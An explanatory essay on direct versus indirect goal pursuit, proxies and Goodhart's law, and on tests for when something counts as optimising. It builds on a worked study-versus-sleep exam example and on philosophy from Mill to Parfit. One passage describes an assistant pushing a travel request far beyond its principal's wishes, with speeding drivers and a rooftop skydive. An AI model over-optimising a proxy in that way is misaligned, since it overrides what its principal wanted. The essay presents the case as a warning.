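# Pursuing a goal directly or indirectly, and when the indirect way still counts as optimising it

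## What is the difference between pursuing a goal directly and indirectly?

Pursuing a goal directly means choosing each step for its visible and immediate contribution to the goal. A student with ten hours left before an exam does this if she studies all night because every hour at her desk covers more of the course. Pursuing a goal indirectly means taking steps that do not advance the goal themselves but lead to a better result. The student does this if she studies for part of the night and then sleeps, which covers no more of the course but may help her do better in the exam.

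The same choice turns up in several fields, usually under another name. Moral philosophers ask whether someone who wants to be happy should aim at happiness. Managers argue over whether a firm earns more by pursuing profit or by caring about its product. Machine learning researchers have to give a program something to maximise, and often they cannot give it what they actually want. Each case has an original goal, meaning the outcome that decides whether the effort succeeded, as the exam score does for the student.

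Which goal counts as the original one depends on where one stops asking why the person wants it. The University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values*, a beginner's text on reasoning, gives the example of a person who wants a dog because she wants company, so the dog is both something she wants and a means to something else. The Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, a reference entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, mentions a student who wants good grades only because they lead to a job. The exam score is then a step towards the job, though for the ten hours before the exam it can be treated as the original goal.

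### The exam in numbers

Suppose the student studies for h hours and sleeps for s hours, with h + s = 10, and that her score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

score = h/(h + 4) × (0.4 + 0.6 × min(s/8, 1))

The numbers are fictional. The factor h/(h + 4) is the share of the course she knows after h hours of study. She knows half of it after four hours. Each hour adds less than the one before, with the first adding 20 percentage points and the tenth about 2. The bracket is the share of what she knows that she can produce in the exam. It is 0.4 with no sleep and rises by 0.075 for each hour she sleeps, up to eight hours.

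| Hours of study | Hours of sleep | Share of course known | Share she can produce | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The very best split is about 4.8 hours of study to 5.2 of sleep, but it beats five and five by less than a thousandth of a point. (Real students do cut their sleep before tests, and Estevan, Sardi and colleagues (2021), in *Should I study or should I go (to sleep)?*, found that those who slept longer scored higher, though a survey cannot establish that the sleep was the cause.)

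Sleep raises the score here even though it isn't study. The student who has studied for five hours and has five left scores 0.22 if she watches television, 0.29 if she keeps studying, and 0.43 if she sleeps. She scores highest with sleep even though she knows less of the course than if she had studied all night. Because of the multiplication, sleep raises the return on the study she has already done.

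The word "visible" in the definition of direct pursuit matters because whether sleep counts as a direct step depends on what the student can see. If a dial on her desk showed the score she would get if the exam began at that moment, it would read 0.171 after three hours of study. A fourth hour of study would raise it to 0.200 and an hour of sleep would raise it to 0.204, so even a student who looked only one hour ahead would choose sleep. If she kept choosing whichever hour raised the score more, she would finish the night with exactly five hours of study and five of sleep. With the dial, sleep would be a direct step. But students have no such dial. They can see only how many pages they have covered, and an hour of sleep never adds to that number.

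Even a perfect measure of progress can also mislead someone who looks only one step ahead. In reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning, a program learns from numerical rewards for what it does. It tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. Barto points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that a program that takes the largest immediate reward can cut itself off from later ones and end up with a smaller total. A farmer who sells her seed corn has the same problem, even if she knows exactly how much money she has.

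### Comparing whole plans

A planner can avoid both problems by comparing whole schedules instead of single hours. The student lists the eleven ways of dividing the night into whole hours, scores each, and picks five and five because it has the highest score, 0.43. She never has to ask whether an hour of sleep contributes directly or indirectly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, describes a bare version of such a planner. It needs a list of possible actions, a list of possible outcomes, a numerical value for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome given each action. For each action, the planner multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the largest sum. In his example, a man's sister has pneumonia. Her survival is worth 1 and her death 0, and she survives with probability 0.9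 if he gives her penicillin and 0.3 if he does not, so he gives it to her. An "action" may be a whole sequence of acts, such as a night's schedule.

In the calculation, penicillin and sleep have value only through the outcome. Yudkowsky adds that there are far too many possible sequences of acts for anyone to list, so planners use a shortcut. If B usually leads to C, they aim for B and work out how to get it. He warns that this works only where B really does lead to C. For example, a driver needs to get into her car to reach the shop, but she doesn't rip the door off with a steam shovel, because the damaged car might not get her there.

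"Get more sleep" is a shortcut of this kind. It is good advice for the student who was about to study for ten hours. But if she tries to sleep as much as she can, she spends ten hours in bed and scores 0. If she sleeps for eight hours, she scores 0.33, which is better than the all-nighter but well below what she could have scored. The value of an hour of sleep depends on what else is in the schedule, which a student who maximises sleep ignores.

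So "indirect" describes the steps in a plan, not necessarily the planner's aim. The student who sleeps for five hours is trying to get a good score as much as the one who stays up.

In *Obliquity*, an essay arguing that people often reach their goals best by an indirect route, the economist John Kay gives the example of the Panama Canal. The Pacific lies to the west of the Atlantic, but ships crossing to it through the canal travel south-east and come out about 30 miles east of where they went in. The canal's builders took indirect steps towards the Pacific, knowing from good maps that the way there led, for a while, in the wrong direction. But Vasco Núñez de Balboa, the Spaniard who had found the route centuries earlier, was looking for gold, not the ocean, when he reached it.

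Kay calls both obliquity, but his advice on when to be direct makes more sense for one than for the other. He writes that directness is appropriate when the environment is stable, the objective is simple and clear, and one can tell whether one has reached it. The exam meets all of these conditions, since the date is fixed, only the score matters, and the examiner will report it. Yet the student who studies all night still gets 0.29. Kay's conditions are reasonable grounds for keeping a goal in view while planning, but they give no reason to expect that every step of the best plan will look like progress.

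### Means, components and proxies

Sleep is a means to the exam score in the sense that it helps cause it. Philosophers often use "means" more broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), they tend to count anything that may help bring about an end as a means, and it can help in various ways. Flicking a switch causes a room to light up. Registering for a conference meets a precondition for attending it. Vaccination prevents an illness that might have ruined a school year. Playing one measure of a sonata helps bring about the playing of the sonata by being part of it.

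The last of these needs its own name. In a discussion of Aristotle, *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (Wiggins, 1980) distinguishes things that produce a separate end, such as a cloak against the cold or a drug against pain, from things whose existence already counts as a partial realisation of the end. This report calls the first kind "means" and the second kind, such as the measure of the sonata, "components". In the exam, the marks for question seven are a component because they are part of a good score rather than a cause of it.

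Pursuing one component of a goal achieves part of the goal, but it can also use up what the other components need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from Ryan Millsap in which Kenny has reason to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf is one way to bake a loaf, but it uses up the flour he needs for the cake. Similarly, a student who spends a whole exam perfecting one answer has no time left for the other questions.

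A *proxy objective*, or proxy, is a quantity that someone measures or maximises in place of the original goal. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health, and citation counts for good research. A proxy need not cause the goal or be part of it. Walking is a means to health, while the step count on a pedometer is a proxy for health. Step counts and health usually rise together, but a person can also raise the count by shaking the pedometer, which doesn't improve her health. Similarly, studying is a means to a good exam score, and hours at the desk become a proxy for that score once the student uses them to judge how well her night went.

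Neth concentrates on proxies that leave out something relevant to the goal, as hours at the desk leave out sleep. He also mentions proxies that include everything relevant but combine it too simply, for instance by giving equal weight to things that matter unequally. A third kind he mentions measures something else that tends to go along with the goal, as when a student judges her night by how many lines she highlighted.

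People use proxies mainly because the real goal is hard to measure, and often impossible to measure in time. The student learns her score after the ten hours are gone, too late to help her decide how to spend them, but she can count pages while she studies. Neth makes the general point that people can use a simplified measure to make decisions when their true values are too complicated to measure.

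A goal may also be pursued indirectly because measuring it directly takes too much work. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, by the AI company OpenAI, gives the example of a language model that should produce helpful and accurate answers. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) A person has to check carefully whether an answer is helpful, and nobody can do that for every answer during training. OpenAI therefore trained a second model to predict people's judgements and maximised its predictions instead.

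### How hard a process selects

It also matters how strongly a process selects for high values of whatever it is maximising, which is called *optimisation pressure*. A simple example is what OpenAI calls best-of-n sampling, in which a program produces n answers, scores each by the proxy, and keeps the one with the highest score. The pressure increases with n because the program has more answers to choose from.

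The student can do the same with schedules. Suppose she ranks them by hours at the desk. If she thinks only of studying for three hours or five, she picks five and scores 0.43. If she also thinks of eight, she picks eight and scores 0.37. If she thinks of the all-nighter as well, she picks that and scores 0.29. Each time she considers more options, she finds one that is better by her proxy, but her score drops. If she had ranked the same schedules by score, considering more of them could never have lowered her score.

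*Don't over-optimize things*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another example. Alice, an executive, asks her assistant Bob to get her to a meeting in a nearby city as fast as possible. A taxi would take about 90 minutes and a train slightly longer. Alice assumed Bob would pick one of these, but he keeps looking. He finds a helicopter that would take 65 minutes, then a driver willing to break the speed limit who could do it in 60, and finally plans to use the street outside as a runway and have Alice skydive onto the hotel roof. Bob first thought of taxis and trains because they are usually good ways to travel, but the longer he searched by speed alone, the less that ordinary good sense influenced his choice.

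The pressure is harder to measure than to illustrate. OpenAI uses the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the selected results depart from what the program would have produced without selection. For best-of-n sampling it grows roughly with the logarithm of n, so going from ten options to a hundred adds about as much pressure as going from a hundred to a thousand. This measure works when there is a well-defined pool to draw from. For pressure in general, *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how much is being applied as a difficult question, and suggests that people who ask it may be trying to combine incompatible conceptual models. Bob's search has no obvious pool, but he fairly clearly pushed harder than Alice wanted.

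The student with the five-and-five schedule is clearly optimising her score. It is less clear whether Balboa was optimising his goal, or whether a student is optimising her score if she sleeps well out of habit, never thinks about the exam, and still scores 0.43. When does an indirect method count as optimising the original goal, and what does that imply for judging proxies, which are always different from the goal?

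## When does an indirect method count as optimising the original goal?

One can judge a method by its results, by the reason someone uses it, or by what goes on inside the person or machine that uses it. Researchers have proposed tests of each kind, and the tests give different answers even in simple cases. Five cases show most of these differences. In the first four, the student again has ten hours left before her exam, and her best split in whole hours is five for study and five for sleep.

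- *Planned sleep.* She compares the eleven schedules, picks five and five, and scores 0.43.
- *Sleep from habit.* She goes to bed at the same time every night, exam or no exam. This happens to leave five hours for study and five for sleep, and she scores 0.43.
- *Lucky accident.* She means to study all night but falls asleep at her desk after five hours. She scores 0.43.
- *Failed attempt.* She plans five and five, but a party next door keeps her awake for all five hours in bed. She scores 0.22.
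- *Evolution.* Animals that leave more descendants pass on more of their genes, so each generation tends to be better at leaving descendants. Nobody planned this.

### Judging by results

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures optimisation by how small a target someone hits. List everything that could have happened, rank the outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and find the share q that are at least as good as what did happen. Then

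optimisation power = log₂(1/q)

The unit is the bit, and each extra bit means that the share is half as large. A one-in-a-million outcome has about 20 bits.

Five hours of study and five of sleep is the best of the student's eleven schedules, so q is 1/11 and she gets 3.5 bits. If she studies all night, nine of the eleven schedules are at least as good as hers, and she gets 0.3 bits. Whether her steps looked like progress doesn't affect the calculation, so sleeping can count as optimising her exam score.

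One weakness of the measure here is that its value depends on how one lists the possibilities. If the student could divide her night into half-hours, she would have 21 possible schedules. Five and five would still be the best, but it would now score 4.4 bits, even though she did exactly the same thing.

The other problem is that a student who arrives at five and five by habit or accident also gets 3.5 bits. Repetition helps rule out accident. A student who picks schedules at random will hit five and five one night in eleven, so one good night is weak evidence of optimisation. If she hits it before ten exams in a row, she has 35 bits, and a random student would manage that about once in 26 billion tries. But repetition doesn't distinguish a student who plans her night around the exam from one who always goes to bed at the same time. Yudkowsky therefore adds another condition, that there must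 be no better explanation that leaves optimisation out. If a coin always comes up heads, we don't need to suppose that it is optimising for heads. Similarly, "she always goes to bed at one" explains ten nights of five and five without mentioning the exam.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a good result can even be evidence against optimisation. If any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits suggests that none was present, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

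The failed attempt gets 0.3 bits for its outcome. Yudkowsky mentions that one can instead rate a plan by how few of the possible plans have an expected result as good. Before the party started, the student's plan had the best expected result of the eleven, so it gets 3.5 bits. This seems a fairer description of what she did, but it requires knowing each plan's expected result.

### Recovering from disturbances

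Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, also looks at outcomes, but asks how reliably a system returns to them. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of end points, even when something disturbs it on the way. His first example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it continues from the new number and still arrives at 1.414. Another example is a ball in a valley, which rolls to the bottom from wherever one puts it. A satellite isn't an optimising system, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

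Optimisation comes in degrees. A ball alone in a valley will stop at a barrier, while a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. Flint therefore counts the valley with the robot as a stronger optimising system than the valley without it.

Suppose a visitor takes up the first four of the student's ten hours. If the student plans, she studies for four of the remaining six hours, sleeps for two, and scores 0.275. If she goes by habit, she studies for one hour until her usual bedtime, sleeps for five, and scores 0.155. Her habit brings her back to her bedtime, not to the higher score she could still have got. If a flatmate wakes the accidental sleeper, she goes back to her books, because she was heading for an all-nighter.

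An optimising system can still miss its target, because there are always disturbances too large for it. A ball placed outside the valley, for example, rolls somewhere else. The party next door was such a disturbance, though on most nights the student's plan would have worked despite a bit of noise.

Flint deliberately leaves intentions out of what counts as optimising. A tree is an optimising system because it keeps growing towards its full size after someone cuts off a branch, or even cuts through the trunk. He also says that the question of which part of a system is "really" optimising may have no answer. A person trying to make money needs a working liver, but it would be absurd to call the liver a money-maximiser. Flint instead treats the person and the economy together as an optimising system. Similarly, it makes more sense to ask whether a student is optimising their exam score than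 whether an hour of their sleep is.

### Asking why the method is used

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at reducing the flow of water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this example to argue that good results are not enough. If the pipe were wider, the rock would be the same size. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is different, since it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. They propose that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects on the world. (The philosopher Peter Railton put a similar condition on people who do not aim at the good they hope to do.)

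Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, with probability 0.30. Now swap the chances for the cheese. A mouse that has had time to learn about the change should start heading left, and if it does, the cheese was its reason for heading right.

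We can also change the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Heading left then takes it to the right-hand square with probability 0.75, and it again gets the cheese with probability 0.70, so a mouse that wants the cheese should set off in the opposite direction. A mouse that learns to do this is pursuing the cheese indirectly, and it passes the test for the same reason as when it walked straight there.

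If the student planned her night, she passes the test, because she would stay up if sleep no longer improved her score but was otherwise the same. The failed attempt also passes, because the test depends on how she chose, regardless of what the neighbours did. The accidental sleeper fails because she didn't choose to sleep.

By this test, a habit may not adapt on its own, but it can count as adaptive when considered together with the process that produced it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that made it does adapt. They give the same answer for a program trained by reinforcement learning. After training, the program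 usually behaves in a fixed way and will not adjust to a new environment, but training in that environment would have produced a different program. Likewise, a researcher may run a program that searches for novelty because it reaches the goal more often, and the researcher, not the program, would switch to another method if it stopped doing so.

So whether the student's bedtime counts as optimising her exam score depends on where it came from. If she chose it after noticing that she did badly in exams when tired, the habit together with its history counts. If her parents imposed it to get some peace in the evening, it doesn't, even though she sleeps just as much and gets the same score.

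### Predicting behaviour from the goal

The thermostat shows that adaptation can be a yes-or-no question with an awkward answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace it with a quantity. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that one is justified in ascribing a goal to something to the extent that this helps to predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

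MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

U is a utility function, which scores each outcome by how well it meets the supposed goal. π is the agent's actual behaviour, given as the probability of each choice in each situation. The sum runs over the agent's decisions. Pa_D is what the agent can observe when making decision D, and |D| is the number of options it has there. E_π is the average over what the agent actually does.

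The predictions π′ come from assuming that the agent achieves some average level of U and is otherwise as random as possible. There is one prediction for each level the agent could reach, so a clumsy agent can still count as having a goal. MEG takes the prediction that best fits the agent's behaviour and measures how much better it fits than the assumption that every option is equally likely.

In the simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on one side and walks towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives 0.8. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to what the mouse does, which is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A prediction of 0.5 for each side scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walked to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible value for a single choice between two options.

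An indirect route can also score highly. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a grid where an agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top edge between the corners, and wind sometimes blows the agent upwards, so it has to go down and around. The best behaviour had a MEG of 37.8. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best behaviour's MEG dropped to 18.9. More ways of moving around the grid do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

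MEG is less useful for distinguishing the plan from the habit. If every night before an exam is alike, both students choose five and five every time, and both get ln 11 (about 2.4), the maximum for a choice among eleven schedules. A student who spent all ten hours in bed before every exam and always scored 0 would get the same figure, because her choices are just as predictable from the score, with the sign reversed. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the figure negative in such cases. Separating plan from habit requires observing nights that differ, such as nights with a visitor. MacDermott and colleagues concede that MEG covers only the circumstances in which one has observed the agent. They suggest that deliberately changing those circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from ones that merely correlate with them.

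Varying the circumstances may still leave the student's final goal unclear. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect a target only through some intermediate state, the agent looks at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the target. Suppose the student's night affects her score only through how much she knows and how rested she is in the morning. Then a goal about her condition in the morning explains her behaviour at least as well as a goal about her score. Her behaviour can show that she is steering towards that condition without showing whether she wants it for the exam.

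### Looking inside

One response is to look at a system's mechanism instead of inferring its goal from its behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, quoted by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski in *Selection vs Control* (2019), defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective the system itself represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything. By this definition, the student with her eleven schedules is an optimiser, including on the night of the party, but the student with the bedtime is not.

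Demski thinks this leaves out too much, because plants achieve complicated things in complicated environments without any obvious search. He divides optimisation into selection and control. In selection, a process can try many options, get feedback on each, and throw away all but the last. Training a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights is an example. In control, there is only one path, and every step on it affects the result. For example, a heat-seeking missile has only one flight, so it has to use its sensor readings to correct its course along the way.

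The student uses both selection and control. She is selecting when she compares schedules on paper, where she can consider the all-nighter without committing to it. The night itself is a control problem, since she gets only one. Demski points out that a search inside a controller can do no better than the controller's model of the world. In the failed attempt, she selected perfectly among the schedules, but her model didn't include the party.

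The distinction also partly explains why counting bits is difficult. A selection process usually has a list of possibilities to count, but for a controller, someone has to decide what else could have happened, and people may reasonably disagree, as with the hours and half-hours.

Machine learning has a related distinction between direct and amortised optimisation. A program optimises directly if it works out the best response to each situation as it arises, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves and replies before each turn. In amortised optimisation, a program first learns from many solved cases which kinds of response suit which kinds of situation, and can then respond to a new case almost at once, without a search. Most of the computation happens in training, and all the later uses draw on it.

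Direct optimisation means that the search happens at the time of the decision, whereas direct pursuit means that each step makes visible progress. A chess program that gives up its queen to win ten moves later is optimising directly but pursuing the win indirectly. The student who plans to sleep is doing the same. If she slept because she had learned to from years of exams, she would still be pursuing her score indirectly, but the optimisation would be amortised. If she had learned to stay at her desk instead, the optimisation would still be amortised, but the pursuit would be direct.

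Amortised optimisation depends on the new case being like the old ones. If the student's bedtime comes from years of morning exams, she will probably keep to it before an afternoon exam, even though she could sleep later. A student who plans would notice the difference if she had time to plan.

### When planning costs too much

The student's ten hours have to include any time she spends planning, and working out a schedule could easily take one of them. If it does, and she then divides the remaining nine in the best possible way, she scores 0.39. She would have scored 0.43 by following the crude rule "half study, half sleep" without any calculation.

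The idea behind this is *bounded optimality*, a term that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz used in the 1980s and that Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian later defined formally. A program is bounded-optimal for a particular machine if no other program it can run would do better, once computing time is taken into account. The best program for a limited machine need not compute the best action. It may be a rule of thumb that makes no reference to the goal, in which case the optimising is done when the rule is chosen.

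Bounded optimality makes habit look much better. The student with the fixed bedtime might be using the best method available to someone with ten hours and a lot to read. But bounded optimality is a property of the method, and a student can pick up an excellent method by accident. If one student adopts "half study, half sleep" because she likes symmetry and another adopts it after testing it over twenty exams, their methods are equally good. Rating methods instead of single nights therefore removes most of the luck in how a night turns out, but not the luck in which method a student picked up.

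### The tests side by side

| Test | Planned sleep | Sleep from habit | Lucky accident | Failed attempt | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power of the outcome | 3.5 bits | 3.5 bits | 3.5 bits | 0.3 bits | Very high |
| Returns to the goal after a disturbance | Yes | No, returns to the bedtime | No | Yes, if the disturbance is small | Yes, short of extinction |
| Would change if the method stopped working | Yes | Only if one includes how the habit arose | No | Yes | Yes, over generations |
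| Goal predicts behaviour over many trials | Strongly | Strongly, if all nights are alike | Hardly | Strongly | Unclear what counts as a decision |
| Searches using a represented objective | Yes | No | No | Yes | Searches, but represents no objective |
| Selection or control | Both | Control, of bedtime | Neither | Both | Selection |
| Direct or amortised | Direct | Amortised, if past exams shaped it | Neither | Direct | Amortised, in inherited instincts |
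| Best method for a limited agent | If planning is quick | If nights are alike | No method to rate | If nights are usually quiet | Unclear |

Doing better on the original goal is not sufficient for optimising it. The accidental sleeper did as well as the planner by failing at what she was trying to do. It is also not necessary, at least on a single occasion, because the student who lay awake listening to the party was trying to optimise her score as much as anyone.

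Requiring an internal search is too strict. It would exclude evolution, which has produced eyes and wings, and any habit, however carefully someone formed it. It would also mean that the student stops optimising her score as soon as she finds a rule good enough that she no longer needs to plan.

The remaining test is whether the method would change if it stopped serving the goal, and it gives the most sensible answers overall. It counts the failed attempt as optimising and the accident as not, whereas judging by results alone does the opposite. It also explains why habit is a hard case. If the student would move her bedtime after a few bad exams, her sleep is a way of optimising her score even on nights when she doesn't think about it. But if she would keep the bedtime regardless, it is a pleasant habit that happens to help. Balboa is an easier case, because he was looking for gold and reached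 the Pacific without optimising for it. He would presumably have gone elsewhere if he had learned there was no gold, but learning there was no ocean would have made little difference to him.

Whether a student is optimising her exam score is a matter of degree, since she may respond to some changes and miss others. It is also a poor guide to how well she is doing. A student who changes her schedule after every exam, always for the worse, is trying to optimise her score but is bad at it. Results over many exams measure how good she is at it.

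### Is everything an optimiser?

If optimisation is defined too loosely, everything counts as an optimiser. *Defining optimization*, an essay on the difficulties of the concept, raises the objection that whatever a system does, one can claim it was optimising for exactly that outcome. By this definition, a student who watches television for five hours has successfully optimised for watching five hours of television.

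MacDermott and colleagues block this by defining the goal over variables that leave out the agent's own actions, and mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative. Flint blocks it by requiring the set of end points to be smaller than the set of starting points. This disqualifies the bottle cap, since the water starts in the bottle and stays there.

Some people doubt that the objection needs blocking. Kaj_Sotala's LessWrong post *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law* linked to an argument that any goal one can write down is itself a proxy. In the comments in 2020, Dagon suggested that any given decision can be an optimisation of something, even if the person's decisions are inconsistent with each other. Davidmanheim replied that such a model predicts nothing and so isn't useful. Demski agreed with Dagon that if one looks only at behaviour, some set of values will justify any set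 of actions, but he added that people use more than behaviour to judge what someone values.

Demski also argued that many intelligent processes are not best understood as optimisation. One of his examples was Bayesian updating, in which a person revises beliefs in proportion to the evidence and doesn't really maximise anything. He wrote that calling a process optimisation often explains very little about it. Dagon then retreated from the claim that "decisions are an optimization process" to the narrower claim that intentionality is one.

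In the same thread, Gordon Seidoh Worley defended a broad definition that counts any feedback loop as optimisation. Demski gave snow as a counterexample. Snow makes a planet more reflective, so the planet absorbs less heat, gets colder, and gets more snow. This is a feedback loop, but it seems strange to say that the planet is optimising for snow. Someone who tries options at random and keeps the best is clearly optimising, but it is hard to see a feedback loop there, because finding one improvement doesn't help to find the next. Worley was happy to count both cases as optimisation. That makes the definition hard to refute with counterexamples, but a definition this broad is not much help in deciding whether the student's sleep serves her exam.

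The objection is strongest when someone picks the goal after seeing the behaviour. In the exam example, the goal was fixed in advance. If the student is optimising her score, she will stay up if sleep stops helping, and this prediction could turn out to be false. The television watcher may be optimising something, but she would have watched the same programmes whatever their effect on her score.

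In a comment on *Don't over-optimize things*, David Johnston distinguishes "proxy optimization", which means specifying a proxy and a set of plans and searching for the best plan, from the optimality of the plan, which means what actually happens and how good it is. He writes that there is no verb for achieving the second because nobody can simply make something as good as it can be. Even someone who maximises an expected result is maximising a proxy.

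If Johnston is right, the student who compared eleven schedules was, strictly speaking, optimising a formula for her exam score rather than the score itself. If the formula is wrong about how much sleep she needs, a faultless search would give her a poor plan. But the same test applies to the formula as to the sleep. She is using the formula to optimise her score if she would correct it after an exam that went worse than it predicted, and she is optimising the formula itself if she would go on maximising it whatever score she got.

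## Can a goal give its holder reason not to aim at it?

The student's step was indirect, but she went to bed for the sake of her exam score, and so far she has been able to keep the score in mind without lowering it. But suppose she lies awake because she keeps thinking about how much she needs the sleep. She would do better if she stopped thinking about the exam, so her goal gives her a reason not to aim at it. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem using happiness as the example.

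### The paradox of hedonism

John Stuart Mill recalls in *Autobiography* (1873) that in the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about at once. He knew he would not, and he spent a miserable winter. He came out of it still believing that happiness was the end of life and the test of every rule of conduct. But he now thought that if you ask yourself whether you are happy, "you cease to be so", and that people become happy only if they aim at something else, such as other people's happiness or an art they pursue for its own sake.

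Mill's own case does not fit this theory neatly. Before the crisis, he was already focused on reforming the world rather than on his own happiness. But he had also relied on reform to make him happy, and used to congratulate himself on choosing a source of happiness that could never run out. Perhaps that was the mistake, or perhaps he was simply depressed. He limits the theory to people with a moderate capacity for enjoyment, whom he takes to be the great majority. His memory of one bad winter is weak evidence about so many people, and psychologists have since run experiments on the question.

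Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, gives a better account of why aiming at pleasure might make it harder to get. Before a game, an ordinary player wants the excitement of the contest and doesn't care about winning. But he won't get much excitement unless he wants to win while he is playing, and a player who keeps thinking about how much he is enjoying himself never wants to win badly enough. Sidgwick thinks the same is true of art and of study, which people enjoy most when they are too curious to think about themselves. He calls this the fundamental paradox of hedonism, where hedonism is the pursuit of one's own pleasure. The paradox hardly affects passive pleasures. A glutton, for example, can look forward to the pleasure of dinner all day and be just as hungry when it arrives.

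Sidgwick calls the pursuit of pleasure "practically self-limiting" rather than futile, meaning that a sensible hedonist will put pleasure out of sight some of the time. The player can want fun when he decides to play, want victory during the game, and think about fun again afterwards. Sidgwick expects this to be easy, because people lose sight of their original goals all the time and the hedonist only has to do so in moderation. The one exception he admits is the joy some people find in giving up their own happiness completely, which nobody can do as a way to be happy. He thinks this joy is too rare to matter much.

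### Parfit on self-defeating theories

If people do worse by a theory's standard when they try to follow it, is the theory at fault? In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) calls a theory *indirectly individually self-defeating* when a person who tries to achieve the aims it gives him will, on the whole, achieve them less well. Robert Adams (1989) explains that the defeat is indirect because it comes from trying or wanting to follow the theory, not from doing what it recommends.

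Parfit's main example is the self-interest theory, according to which it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. He sets aside people who try to follow the theory and fail, such as a thief who keeps getting caught, because the fault is theirs rather than the theory's. He focuses on people who never do anything that is worse for them, but who are worse off because they have this disposition.

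Kate, for example, is a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She loves her work because she cares so much about it. She also works so hard that she collapses with exhaustion and is depressed for a while afterwards. She believes that happiness is what makes a life go well, so she thinks she is acting irrationally each time she overworks. But she would stop only if she cared much less about her books, and then the work would bore her.

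Suppose, using invented numbers, that Kate's love of her work adds 10 to her happiness and her collapses subtract 3, which leaves 7. If she cared less, she would never collapse, but her work would add only 4. She could stop working in time on any given evening, and if she loved her work and always did so, she would have 10. But nobody who cares about her books enough to get the 10 will always stop in time. So the best character Kate could actually have is one that regularly leads her to do what is worse for her.

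Parfit argues that this does not refute the self-interest theory. The theory requires Kate to do whatever is best for her, and that includes keeping her love of her work. If she made herself someone who never acts against her own interests, she would be disobeying the theory, so her boredom would not be an objection to it. Parfit calls Kate's late nights "rational irrationality", because each one is irrational but it would also be irrational for her to get rid of the desire behind them.

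Parfit has a case in which almost everyone would accept that a goal can give its holder reason not to aim at it. An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. If the man opens it, the robber will probably kill them all anyway to get rid of the witnesses. The man has a drug that will make him wildly irrational for a short time. He takes it and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only run away. It was rational for the man to take the drug, although nearly everything he did afterwards was irrational.

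A theory can also be *self-effacing*, meaning that by its own standard everyone should come to believe a different theory. Parfit imagines a world with cheap, accurate lie detectors, where nobody can deceive anyone. Other people would then refuse to make agreements with someone who would break a promise whenever doing so was in their interest. If people could become trustworthy only by believing that it is rational to keep promises even against their own interest, the self-interest theory would imply that they should acquire that belief, although it contradicts the theory.

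Self-defeat concerns how well people achieve an aim by trying to achieve it, while self-effacement concerns what they should believe. A self-effacing theory can still be true, and everyone who gives it up may be better off by its own standard. Parfit sees no reason to assume that the truth about what to do is also the best thing to believe, though it is natural to hope so.

### Criterion and decision procedure

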